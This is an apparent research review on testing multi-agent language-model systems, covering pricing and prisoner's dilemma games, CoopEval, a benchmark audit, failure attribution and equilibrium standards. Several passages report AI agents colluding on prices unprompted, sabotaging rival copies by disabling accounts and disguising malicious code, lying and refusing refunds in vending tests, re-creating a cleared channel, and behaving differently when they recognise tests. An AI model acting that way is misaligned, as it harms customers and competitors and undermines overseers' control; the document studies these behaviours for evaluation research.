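Some group failures appear in very small games. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents, all of which paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise their own profit. The textbook equilibrium for one round of this game is a price close to cost, because each seller gains by undercutting the others. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected together, which ruined their scores.

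Another of Anthropic's experiments is more favourable to the critics. Agents shared a computer system that could run only a limited number of jobs, and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. A game theorist would recognise this as a social dilemma, but probably wouldn't have listed such a program among the possible moves. The designer of a fixture game chooses the moves in advance, so an agent can't reveal a danger by inventing a new move. This is probably the best reason to run some realistic tests early.

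Once researchers know about a dangerous move, they can often build a game around it. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) does this for the Hugging Face incident, using a kind of game theory designed for very large populations of players. One of its theorems gives an environmental condition under which no agent attacks, whatever the agents' exposure to detection or the weight they put on collective benefit. This claim is testable and could help someone design a safer environment, but the model was built after the incident.

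Realistic tests also often fail to show that interaction between agents caused a failure. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on the security of multi-agent systems, found that evaluations often have this problem. An attack that succeeds against a team of five agents, for example, might have succeeded just as easily against one. The review recommends also running a single-actor version where a comparable one exists, but only six of the works it examined had done so.

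Long tasks present a similar problem. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, imagine an agent that must make four repairs to a program and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when tested separately. Even if the repairs get no harder in sequence, the agent will complete all four only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. If it actually completes them 10% of the time, its failure rate on separate repairs doesn't explain the whole decline. The long test alone would not reveal this gap between 41% and 10%. Perhaps the agent's earlier changes damaged the code, or it lost track of the goal.

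Peng and colleagues cite a benchmark on which agents scored about 80% or more when they attempted each stage of a software project from a clean start, but the best score for working through a project continuously was 38%. Critics of small tests can fairly say that the separate scores greatly overstate how well agents handle a whole project. Supporters can answer that testers need those scores to work out why the continuous ones are low. However, the short tests that Peng and colleagues recommend are stages of the long task itself, carried out by the same agent with the same tools, whereas a game like matching pennies is not a stage of a long task like running vending machines.

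### Could an agent collude, and would it?

Many existing tests of groups are themselves games. A literature search from 2025 began with 500 results from Google Scholar and ended with 32 papers on evaluating several language-model agents together. It sorted the failures they measured into three types. Miscoordination means that agents with the same goal fail to work together effectively. Conflict means that agents with partly different goals cause harm, and collusion means that agents cooperate when they shouldn't. Of the 32 papers, 26 measured miscoordination, roughly half measured conflict, and only 5 measured collusion. (Some papers measured more than one.)

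All five collusion papers used party games. Three used Avalon or Werewolf, in which players belong to secret teams, and the other two used word-guessing games. Hardly any of the 32 papers simulated a danger that AI companies plan for, such as an agent that persuades people on a large scale or acquires resources on its own. The search was small and mostly one person's work, so it may have missed papers, but the gap in collusion research is striking.

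Party games can help show whether an agent could collude. An agent that often wins at Werewolf can evidently hide its intentions and manipulate other players. Its wins are much weaker evidence that it would collude elsewhere, because the rules of Werewolf encourage deception and every player expects it. Similarly, skill at bluffing in poker does not suggest that a person is likely to commit fraud.

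A more realistic setting doesn't necessarily solve this problem. One of the search's suggestions for a better test is to give two AI researchers, an engineer and a supervisor, the secret goal of misreporting an experiment, and see whether they can fool a neutral judge. This resembles a real danger much more closely than Werewolf does, but it still measures only whether the agents can deceive, because the tester has told them to. Anthropic's pricing game comes closer to measuring whether agents would misbehave without being told to, since its agents were supposed to pursue profit and came up with the cartel themselves.

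### Four objections to cooperation games

Cecilia Elena Tilli's LessWrong essay, originally the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, argues against another round of the prisoner's dilemma. Tilli thinks classic games have been useful for illustrating how cooperation fails, but she rejects the inference from an agent's cooperation in a toy experiment to its cooperation in the real world. Using matching pennies to test whether an agent can randomise doesn't require that inference, so her objections apply mostly to tests of character.

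She objects that the games are too simple, but she also concedes that complicated scenarios are hard to interpret, which is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to start with such scenarios. If an agent in a long trade negotiation never cheats its partner, it may be cooperative, or it may never have noticed that it could cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma, the tester can at least be sure that the agent was given the option.

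Tilli also points out that language models' behaviour depends heavily on context. The wording of a game can change a model's choices even when the payoffs stay the same, and the famous games are probably in the training data. A tester can reduce both problems by inventing new payoff tables and writing several stories for each. If the choices change with the story, a single score for cooperativeness means little. But a vending simulation also has a story, usually a much longer one, and rewriting it ten ways would take far more work. The objection is therefore a weak reason to prefer a simulation, though it does show that testers shouldn't trust one version of one game.

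She also objects that models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, and a scenario unlike anything they meet in ordinary use may be easy to recognise. This matters more for tests of character than of competence, because an agent that knows its honesty is being tested may behave unusually well, whereas it has no obvious reason to do worse on an arithmetic test. Agents may also recognise simulated businesses as tests. Kapoor and colleagues largely avoid artificial surroundings by using the actual App Store, but an agent in a real setting can do real damage, so testing there becomes less attractive as the behaviour under test becomes more dangerous.

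### Do the agents of late 2026 pursue goals?

Tilli's remaining objection is that the agents of her time were not very strategic or goal-oriented. An agent may cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because it doesn't understand how to do better. A tester who mistakes this for good character may be surprised by a more capable successor that defects.

This objection has become less convincing for agents with a definite task. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Copies of every model tested began to sabotage one another. They disabled rivals' accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rivals' programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. These agents were certainly pursuing a goal. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended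 in a truce, although in some of them one agent first locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

Anderson draws a similar lesson from the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI cleared the agents' original message board without realizing what it was, and the agents eventually set up another. He thinks agents can be dangerous if they strongly pursue a goal within one context, even if they don't pursue it in every context.

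Agents are less reliable when nobody has defined success. Kozobarich describes a brainstorm in the AI Village that began when one agent proposed an artwork visible from a satellite. Another agent cut this down to a scavenger hunt, but within five minutes the plan had grown to include buried time capsules, environmental sensors and coordination across 24 time zones. Other agents stopped too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly promised to make progress and then quit with 80 minutes left, and the organisers eventually added automatic reminders for idle agents. Some of the Village's models are old by late 2026, so this may be less of a problem for newer ones.

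The objection is therefore now weaker against fixture games than against many open-ended environments. "Earn as many points as possible" is about as definite as a goal can be. A tester can also check for incompetence directly, by having the agent play a program whose strategy it knows. If the agent finds the best response there and then cooperates in a game where defecting would earn more points, incompetence is a much less likely explanation. If it fails against the known program, the tester can infer little from its cooperation. Tilli's worry is thus a reason to run at least one small solved game before interpreting a larger test.

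The more strongly an agent pursues its goals, the more likely evaluators are to mistake instruction-following for a general tendency to defect. An agent told to earn points may defect because it follows instructions well, so its defection is weak evidence of what it would do without them.

### Measuring properties instead

Tilli instead proposes breaking cooperation down into the abilities and tendencies that produce it. Researchers would measure how strongly an agent has each property, and separately study how that property affects the outcomes of interactions between agents. As an example of the second, she cites a finding that agents manage a shared resource more sustainably when they consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

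Tilli's list of properties, which grew out of a 2025 workshop, has five groups and is not meant to be complete. It includes trustworthiness, which involves keeping commitments even when doing so puts the agent at a disadvantage, and third-party sanctioning, the extent to which an agent punishes those who break a norm. It also includes exploitability, by which she means how easily other agents can take advantage of an agent and whether it protects itself. Her definition is broader than the game-theoretic measure, but it includes the kind of weakness an agent has when it shows heads 60% of the time.

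This approach uses simulations to check predictions. Suppose researchers think that agents that keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them will preserve a shared fishery for longer. They could first measure promise-keeping in many short tasks with different stories, so that no single wording decides the result. Then they could run the fishery with groups that contain different numbers of promise-keepers. If the fish disappear equally fast in every group, the researchers learn that either the prediction was wrong or the short tasks didn't measure promise-keeping, which is more than they would learn from watching one fishery collapse.

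Tilli's approach is closer to the staged strategy than her essay's title suggests. Both begin with small, controlled tests and use richer ones later. Solved games are also good at measuring some of the properties she wants to understand, such as the ability to identify equilibria. But she would choose each test to study a particular property, whereas a tester who picks the prisoner's dilemma because it is famous may not know what it measures.

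Tilli's proposal has weaknesses too. She worries that researchers might define a property badly or omit an important one and then have to discard much of their analysis. The properties also overlap, and an agent may show one in some groups but not others. A version of the proposal for a 2026 conference, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, includes "interactive properties", which appear only in relation to other agents. Nobody can measure such a property by examining an agent alone, which supports part of the critics' case for testing groups.

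An agent's properties can also change with training. In Vending Bench Arena, where agents run competing vending businesses, Claude models lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds. According to Anderson, Anthropic blamed training that taught the models about business and how to resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. A developer that relied on measured properties would have to measure them again after each such change, so the tests would have to be cheap enough to repeat.

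## Can a failure be traced to its cause?

Supporters of fixture games say the main benefit is being able to trace a failure to its cause. When an agent's vending machines stood empty in AutoVend, Shi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model, the prompt or the surrounding software had caused this. In a small game, a tester can change one of these, keep everything else the same and replay the game, hundreds of times if necessary.

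### One change at a time

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, used this method to find out what gets language models to cooperate. Six models (counting Gemini 3 Flash twice, with reasoning on and off) played four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, against one another in every combination. The researchers then added a rule to each game, which they call a cooperation mechanism, and had the models play again. The models, the basic payoffs and the instruction to earn as many points as possible stayed the same. A score of 0 is what players earn if everyone defects, and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

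| Mechanism | What it adds to the game | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.072 |
| Repetition | The same players meet again and see recent moves | 0.587 |
| Reputation, short history | Partners change each round, and players see a new partner's recent rounds | 0.321 |
| Reputation, long history | Players also see the rounds of their partner's earlier partners | 0.227 |
| Mediation | Players can hand their decision to a mediator whose rule is public | 0.695 |
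| Contracts | Players can agree on payments that depend on their moves | 0.801 |

With no mechanism, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost all the time. The same models did very well in the same games once they could make contracts, so the original rules were the main reason for the low score. A tester who saw only the results without contracts might wrongly conclude that the models couldn't see the benefits of cooperation.

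A contract can help by making cooperation the better choice for each player. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose the players agree that a lone defector will pay the cooperator 2. The defector then ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so each player gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

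Tewolde and colleagues could rule out the possibility that the other mechanisms scored lower because they give players too little reason to cooperate. With repetition, for example, there was an 80% chance of another round after each one, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Suppose a player's partner cooperates until someone defects, then defects for ever. Cooperating throughout earns an average of 2 × 5 = 10 points. Defecting at once earns 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 7. The researchers proved that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under every mechanism in the table, so rational players could have scored 1 even with the reputation rules, whereas nobody can work out a comparable figure for a vending simulation.

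The proof isn't enough to trace every failure to its cause, because these games also have bad equilibria. If everyone always defects and turns down every contract, no player gains by changing strategy alone. So a model that defects under a reputation rule may be making a mistake or responding sensibly to partners it expects to defect, and its score doesn't show which.

A failure under a contract can be traced further. The models wrote the contracts themselves and voted on which one to use, so a bad result could come from a poor contract or from a model ignoring a good one. Since a contract produces a new payoff table, the researchers could compute whether cooperation was an equilibrium under each proposal. In the trust game, in which one player decides how much to invest with another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a contract that worked 83% of the time, compared with 50–67% for the other models.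 Under mediation, GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen3-30B often failed to hand their decision to the mediator the group had chosen, which helps explain why mediation scored lower than contracts.

The researchers also removed one possible cause of failure in advance. Language models are bad at choosing at random, as GENSTRAT found, so the models could state probabilities and let the software draw the move. In its written reasoning, GPT-4o sometimes identified an action that was better whatever the others did, then randomised anyway to stay unpredictable.

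It is much less clear which part of a mechanism produced its effect. Contracts came with a round of proposals and a vote, whereas repetition did not. The payments may have produced the cooperation, or the vote may have helped by giving everyone a single plan to follow. Reputation differs from repetition in two ways: partners change, and agents have a more complicated history to read. Tewolde therefore warns in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the scores compare particular implementations, and that other versions of the same mechanisms could rank differently.

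Tewolde suggests that the models did better when a mechanism was easy to understand. A contract states the new incentives outright, while a reputation system requires a model to interpret other players' past behavior. Some results from the prisoner's dilemma support this. The reputation rules worked better when the models saw fewer past rounds. They also worked better when another round was less likely, although that should have weakened the incentive to cooperate. The longer history also scored worse than the shorter one, but the margins of error overlap. A tester could check this explanation by replacing only the history with a one-line summary of the partner's record.

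Opponents also affect the results. Tewolde and colleagues simulated people gradually switching to the models that earned most, and the score for repetition rose from 0.587 to 0.992. This suggests that much of the original shortfall came from the mix of players rather than the rule. Individual match-ups are harder to explain because the researchers ran each one only three times. They rely on averages over more than 50,000 decisions and don't claim statistical significance for any one pair.

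### A benchmark with the wrong answer

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* re-examines a benchmark in which seven models played 1,855 games. Mateo Pechon-Elkins and Jon Chun, who had released the benchmark, withdrew many of their results after checking them against the raw transcripts.

In one of the games, Strategic Claim, two players each receive a secret value from 1 to 6, with every value equally likely. Each then claims a value, which may be higher than the real one but not lower, and sets a threshold for challenging the other player. A player challenges any claim at or above the threshold. The payoffs have two parts:

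- The higher claim earns 3 points and the lower one nothing, while a tie earns each player 1.
- A player who challenges a bluff gains 4 and the bluffer loses 4. A player who challenges an honest claim loses 2 and the honest player gains 2.

Let p be the probability that a claim is a bluff. A challenge then earns on average

4p − 2(1 − p) = 6p − 2

which is 0 when p = 1/3. If a larger share of claims were bluffs, it would always pay to challenge, and players would do better to stop bluffing. If the share were smaller, it would never pay to challenge, and players could bluff for free. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed, exactly one claim in three is a bluff, so a challenger neither gains nor loses on average.

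In this equilibrium, players who hold a 1 or a 2 always bluff, and everyone else is honest. A player with a 1 claims 5 or 6 with equal probability, and a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4 with equal probability. A player holds a 6 with probability 1/6, and holds a 1 but claims 6 with probability 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12. Bluffs therefore make up 1/12 ÷ (1/12 + 1/6) = 1/3 of claims of 6, as required. The same calculation gives 1/3 for claims of 3, 4 and 5.

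The bluffs also have to be worth making. Players claim each number from 3 to 6 a quarter of the time, so a claim of 6 wins three times in four and otherwise ties, which earns 3 × 3/4 + 1 × 1/4 = 2.5 points on average. In equilibrium, the other player challenges a 6 with probability 9/16, so a bluffer loses an average of 4 × 9/16 = 2.25 points to challenges. The bluff therefore earns 0.25 points overall, while an honest claim of 1 or 2 earns nothing. Bluffs of 3, 4 and 5 also earn 0.25 points, because opponents challenge lower claims less often.

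The bluff rate depends on which players one counts. Players bluff with a 1 or a 2 but not with a 3, so the rate among players with a value of 3 or less is 2/3. Among all players it is 2/6, or 1/3.

The first release had used a target of 0.340 for players with a value of 3 or less. That figure came from payoffs the program never used, in which catching a bluff earned 3 points instead of 4. The strategy behind it is also poor in the real game. An opponent can exploit it to gain about 1.05 extra points a round, whereas equilibrium play earns each player only 1.375 points in total.

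Two coincidences made the mistake hard to notice. The target of 0.340 is close to 1/3, which is the correct bluff rate across all players but not among those with low values. The recorded rate among players with low values had also fallen to 0.344 by the last two rounds, which seemed to confirm the target, and the first release reported that play had converged to within 4% of it.

### Models that said nothing

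The harness largely caused the fall to 0.344. It limited each reply to 1,024 tokens (pieces of words), including the model's hidden reasoning. Some models used all their tokens on reasoning and returned an empty answer. The harness then entered a claim of 1 and a threshold of 5, and recorded these as the model's choice. In Strategic Claim, Kimi K2 returned empty answers on 1,274 of its 1,280 turns, and GPT-5-mini on 1,101 of 1,280. Because a player who always claims 1 never bluffs, these entries lowered the measured bluff rate. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun counted only real answers, the bluff rate in the last two rounds was 0.515.

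In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the harness recorded empty answers as defections, and these made up 78% of Kimi K2's moves. The other models cooperated most of the time, so Kimi K2 beat them. The first release had credited Kimi K2 with "strategic defection timing".

These faults also distorted the scores of models that had answered every question. The benchmark rated models by whom they beat, roughly as chess federations rate players. In Strategic Claim, a silent model was very easy to beat because it always claimed 1 and challenged only claims of 5 or more. An opponent with a low value could claim 4 every time and collect 3 points without risk. Such wins inflated the other models' ratings by 43–176 points. A player with a 176-point lead should win about 73% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, the recorded defections lowered the other models' ratings by 116–144 points.

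The first release's main finding depended on these ratings. It was a correlation of −0.95 between skill at Strategic Claim and skill at predicting a partner's confidence, which seemed to show that models had to trade one ability for the other. Among the four models with usable data on both games, the correlation was −0.98 with the ratings as first recorded and −0.36 after Pechon-Elkins and Chun left out the invalid games. With four models, no correlation could have been statistically significant. The ratings were wrong because some of these models' opponents had not really played, not because of any fault in the models' own answers.

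The most awkward fault was in an auction, in which two bidders each have a secret value between 0 and 100. The higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose a bidder's rival always bids half of the rival's value. The rival's bid is then equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 50, so a bid of b (up to 50) wins with probability b/50. A bidder with value v earns on average

(v − b) × b/50

which is highest when b = v/2. Bidding half one's value is therefore the best response to a rival who does the same, and it is an equilibrium if both do it. The harness entered exactly this bid whenever it could not read an answer, which happened on 88.8% of Kimi K2's turns. A model that hardly ever gave a usable bid looked like an almost perfect bidder.

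If the harness had instead entered a bid of 100, Kimi K2 would have lost so much money that someone would probably have investigated. As it was, a tester measuring the model's distance from equilibrium would have found that it was close to zero and had no reason to look further.

The audit does support fixture games in one respect. Pechon-Elkins and Chun could compute the exact solution of the game they had programmed, and it proved that their target was wrong. An open-ended environment would have had no correct rate to compute. But they found the empty answers without the solution, by comparing each recorded move with the text that the model had returned, which testers can do in any environment. They also found a fault in the analysis software that had reversed the result of an experiment on prompt wording.

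A computed answer is also useless if it is for a different game from the one the models played. The first release used backward induction to judge cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but the prompt did not include the 15-round limit. The argument for constant defection didn't apply, so the models that kept cooperating were not necessarily making a mistake.

Testers can guard against the auction fault fairly easily by recording a missing answer as an error. Before testing any model, they can also run a dummy agent that returns nothing. If the dummy gets an excellent score, the harness is broken. Fixture games make it inexpensive to run such checks and to repeat a test that has gone wrong. All the model calls in the audited study cost about $80.

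Open-ended environments can have the same faults, which may be harder to see there. Suppose the harness of a vending simulation treats an empty answer as a decision to do nothing that day. The agent would look passive or forgetful, much like some of the agents in real vending tests, and no one could tell from the sales figures that the harness was at fault.

### Checking the steps of a longer game

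A tester can check parts of an agent's play without solving the whole game. In *GAMEBoT*, Lin, Roberts and colleagues (2025) had 17 models play eight games, including Pong, poker and tic-tac-toe. Before each move, the model had to answer two or three questions whose answers a program could check. In Surround, for example, two players steer growing lines around a grid and try to make each other crash. The model had to state what was in the four neighbouring squares, list the moves available, and determine whether each led to a safe path of at least ten squares. The best model of the time, GPT-4o, averaged only 0.52 out of 1 on such questions.

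The answers were most useful when they didn't match the results. In Pong, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.97 on the questions but only 0.12 on results, where 1 means winning every match and −1 losing every match. It could evidently work out where the ball was going. Lin and colleagues watched recordings and found that it kept lining up the centre of its paddle with the ball, although the prompt told it to use the corner. The game skipped frames, so exact centring was sometimes impossible, and the paddle wobbled back and forth and occasionally missed. The failure was due partly to the model not following the prompt and partly to the design of the game.

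Llama 3.1 70B had a different problem in poker. It answered the questions fairly well compared with the other models but lost money overall, mostly because of a few large errors. When it misread its hand, for example by mistaking two pair for a full house, it bet heavily and lost all its chips. Neither its average score on the questions nor its losses could have shown this alone.

In both cases the questions helped the researchers narrow the search, but people still had to read the logs to find the cause. The questions also change how the agent plays. When GPT-4o with the full prompt played tic-tac-toe against a copy asked only for a move, it won 18 games out of 20. A tester who uses such questions learns how the model plays with their help, and it may make quite different mistakes without them.

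### Adjusting the difficulty of a rich environment

Researchers can also build controls into an open-ended environment. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Alem, a survival world in which three agents explore, mine, build and fight. A single setting determines how hard it is to work together. At higher levels, more tasks need the whole team at once, agents have less time to finish a task that a teammate has started, and they are worse at jobs outside their speciality. The map and the number of joint tasks stay the same, so a change in the score should be due to coordination difficulty.

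The difficulty setting affected programs that had learned this world over a billion steps of trial and error. They earned 21.4% of the maximum reward on the easy level and 15.3% on the hard one. But the 13 language models averaged 6.1% on the easy and medium levels and 6.2% on the hard one. Tessera and colleagues think most of the models coordinated too unreliably for the setting to make much difference.

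Starting with rich environments can make failures hard to trace. If an agent fails almost everywhere, a tester can't tell which conditions make it fail. An easier test, such as a small game in which two players only need to choose the same option, might produce enough successes to compare conditions. Stronger models have since replaced the best of the 13 models, so the richer setting may be more informative now.

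Other comparisons in Alem worked much better. Alem scored joint tasks separately from ordinary progress, which showed that the best two models had different weaknesses. On the hard level, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the available reward for ordinary tasks but only 4.2% for joint ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8% and 17.5%. When Gemini's agents could not send messages, their score fell from 17.5% to 5.3% on joint tasks but only from 13.8% to 11.6% on ordinary ones. The messages therefore helped mainly with coordination.

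Missing information could also explain a low score. In a test on Alem, the open model Gemma 4 31B earned 8.8% on joint tasks when the prompt explained how coordination worked and pointed out joint tasks during play. It earned 0.7% when the prompt gave only the rules of the original game on which Alem is based. A tester who had used only the shorter prompt might have attributed the low score to the model's ability rather than to the missing information.

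These are controlled experiments, and none of them required an equilibrium. But Alem has no standard of correct play. A scripted program with a full view of the world earned 31.1% of the maximum on the easy level and 11.4% on the hard one. Three of the researchers, playing as a team, earned 26.6% on easy and 22.1% on hard. A score of 6% is evidently poor, but nobody knows how much a perfect team could earn or which moves lowered the agents' scores most.

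### Finding the decisive mistake

Most testers have only a long transcript of a failed run, not an environment with adjustable difficulty, and want to know where the run went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether a language model could find the error by reading the transcript. They collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems and had people mark the agent and the step responsible. The best automatic method named the right agent 53.5% of the time, but the right step only 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

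Naming the agent at fault is easier than naming the step, because each agent usually acts many times. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. Knowing the step is usually more useful for fixing the system, because a tester who knows only that the purchasing agent was at fault may still have to read everything that agent did.

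The low figures come from models of early 2025. Researchers have proposed many new methods since then, including *CoLFA* (2026), which tries to separate the step that introduced an error from later steps that passed it on. But accuracy scores can mislead, and *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that the main confounder is the position of the marked step. If most mistakes in a collection occur near the same point in a run, a method can score well by always guessing that point, so the paper reports how much a method improves on such a guess.

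People too find it harder to identify the decisive mistake in long runs. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people independently marked the decisive mistake in each of 486 failed runs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.91 for conversations averaging 29 steps, but 0.67 for programming tasks averaging 120. An automatic method can hardly be expected to match the "correct" answer every time when careful readers disagree about it.

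One way around this is to cause the failure deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Its makers took successful runs, planted one error in each, and kept those that then failed. As with Smith's induced values, the researchers know the cause of each failure because they set it themselves.

The software that plants errors in agent runs can leave clues, and *BLADE* (2026) had to remove records that revealed where the errors were. Some of these runs also have more than one acceptable answer, according to *DeFA* (2026). Natural failures are probably even less clear-cut. If a vending agent misreads a delivery date and also never checks its stock, either mistake might have been harmless without the other, so it makes little sense to ask which was the cause.

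### Running it again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. A finished transcript can show that something happened before a failure, but not that it caused the failure. They cite a study of multi-agent systems in which agents often failed to check their work in successful runs too. A judge could easily blame such a lapse for a failed run, although similar lapses had often done no harm.

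The same objection applies to part of CoopEval. A language model read the players' reasoning and found uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58% of cases under the reputation rules. This is consistent with reputation being hard to understand, but it doesn't prove that the uncertainty caused the defections.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to return to a point in the middle of the run, change one thing in the history that the agent sees, and let it continue. They describe an experiment of this kind with repeated social dilemmas. Its researchers replaced most of an 80-round history with invented rounds in which everyone had cooperated, and one model's rate of cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4%. The bad history had caused that model to defect. (The effect was smaller in weaker models.)

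Researchers have made similar comparisons in richer settings. In one, agents had to repair a series of faults in the same program. They fixed 58.9% when they received a correct version of the program before each repair, but 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier work. Many of the failures therefore came from the state the agents had left the program in, and a tester could establish this without a small game.

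But it can be hard to return to the middle of a run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, restored them, and let a fixed program continue. Each restored run had the same saved state and random seed as the original, yet 9 of the 24 differed from the original when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 differed when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't record how far the environment had got through its list of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that as well, all 24 matched. The final scores were the same throughout, so a tester who checked only those would have missed the differences.

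A tester has far less to save in a repeated matrix game than in an open-ended environment. After nine rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the history is nine pairs of moves, and the tester can type any history into the prompt. The model may still answer the same prompt differently each time, particularly when a company hosts it and the tester can't control how it runs. The tester then has to compare how often each answer occurs over many attempts, which is practical when each attempt is one short reply.

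Companies are beginning to rerun failures from ordinary use. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service agents. Where possible, the system reruns failed cases, changing the model, the written instructions and the tools one at a time. If it still can't isolate the cause, it leaves the cause labeled "unknown". Without this precaution, developers might retrain a model to work around a broken tool.

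The same approach could probably answer some of the questions about AutoVend. A tester could restore the simulation to a day shortly before the machines ran empty and give the agent a report that lists every product instead of only the totals for each machine. If the agent then restocked in most of its attempts, but rarely did so with the original report, the original report would be at least part of the cause. Each attempt would take a few simulated days instead of 180, provided that the tester had saved everything needed to restart from that day.

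## Is the equilibrium the right standard of correct behaviour?

An equilibrium is the right answer for an agent only if the game has just one, the opponent plays its part in it, the agent's designers want that outcome, and the agent knows as much about the game as the calculation assumes. In many popular test games, at least one of these assumptions is false. Supporters of fixture games often say that correct behaviour in them is known, but a tester can know only an equilibrium. Even that takes care, since Pechon-Elkins and Chun at first computed a target for the wrong payoffs.

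### Games with several equilibria

Some of the best evidence comes from *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001). Goeree and Holt paid students to play a series of games once each. They chose pairs of games that differ only in their payoffs, where people play close to equilibrium in one game and far from it in the other.

In one game, two players each choose a whole-number effort level from 110 to 170. Each player's payoff is the lower of the two efforts, minus c for every unit of their own effort, where c is between 0 and 1. If both choose 140, a player who alone raises effort by one unit loses c, and a player who alone lowers it by one unit gains c but loses 1. Neither change raises the player's payoff, so both choosing 140 is an equilibrium. The same is true of every other effort level in the range, so the game has 61 equilibria, not counting any in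 mixed strategies.

Most students chose efforts at or near 170 when c was 0.1, and near 110 when it was 0.9. The equilibria are the same in both versions, but choosing a high effort is much riskier when c is 0.9. A player who chooses 170 then earns 17 if the other does the same and loses 43 if the other chooses 110. A player who chooses 110 earns 11 whatever the other does.

Choosing 110 here is cautious, while choosing 170 aims for a better result. To mark either choice wrong, a tester needs a rule for choosing among equilibria. Economists have proposed several, including one that favours the less risky equilibrium, but Goeree and Holt report no agreement on how to extend that rule beyond games with two players and two actions.

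### Departures that pay

Goeree and Holt's version of matching pennies has only one equilibrium, and people still departed from it. The row player chooses Top or Bottom, and the column player chooses Left or Right. Row wins 80 cents on Top-Left or Bottom-Right and 40 cents otherwise, and Column wins 80 cents when Row wins 40. Goeree and Holt then changed only Row's prize for Top-Left.

| Row's prize for Top-Left | Top: equilibrium | Top: students | Left: equilibrium | Left: students |
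|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 cents | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 cents | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

The equilibrium rate for Top is the same in all three versions because it depends on Column's payoffs, which don't change. Row should choose Top with probability one half, to keep Column indifferent between Left and Right. Hardly anyone does this when a prize of $3.20 is on offer. Even with practice, row players continued to favour Top in a similar game that another researcher ran for up to 50 rounds.

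It is tempting to call this a mistake, but the students who chose Top did well. Column players chose Left 16% of the time, so Top earned an average of

0.16 × 320 + 0.84 × 40 = 84.8 cents

and Bottom earned 0.16 × 40 + 0.84 × 80 = 73.6 cents. A student who tossed a coin, as the equilibrium requires, would have averaged 79.2. Choosing Top was the best response to what the column players actually did. It was also predictable, and a column player who was sure of it would have chosen Right every time and left Row with 40 cents. Whether Top is right depends on how well the opponent has worked this out.

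The gap can be much larger. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim an amount from 180 to 300 cents. Both receive the lower claim, and the higher claimant also pays the other a penalty. Each player earns the most by claiming one cent less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 180. When the penalty was 180 cents, almost 80% of students claimed 180. When it was 5 cents, the average claim was 280. With the 5-cent penalty, claiming 279 against someone who claims 280 earns 284 cents, while the equilibrium claim earns 185.

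The beauty contest poses a similar problem. Players choose a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The equilibrium is 0. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, notes that people's first guesses cluster near 37, which puts the winning number at about 25. Teo also cites a study in which leading models guessed around 18. Scoring by distance from equilibrium would penalise those models, even though they would do better against people than an agent that guessed 0.

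Newer models play the lopsided version of matching pennies much as the students did. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six of them, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. With prizes in the same proportions as the 320-cent version, and with time to reason, the models chose Top in 95–99.7% of replies. In all 16 of the Gemma 4 replies that Foster sampled and read, the model worked out the equilibrium correctly, then gave a reason for picking one action anyway.

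Choosing Top isn't obviously wrong in a single play. Every action in a mixed equilibrium is a best response to the opponent's equilibrium strategy, so a model that meets an equilibrium opponent once loses nothing by choosing Top. But when a company uses the same model in thousands of transactions, an opponent who has learned the habits of one copy can use them against all the others, as Foster points out.

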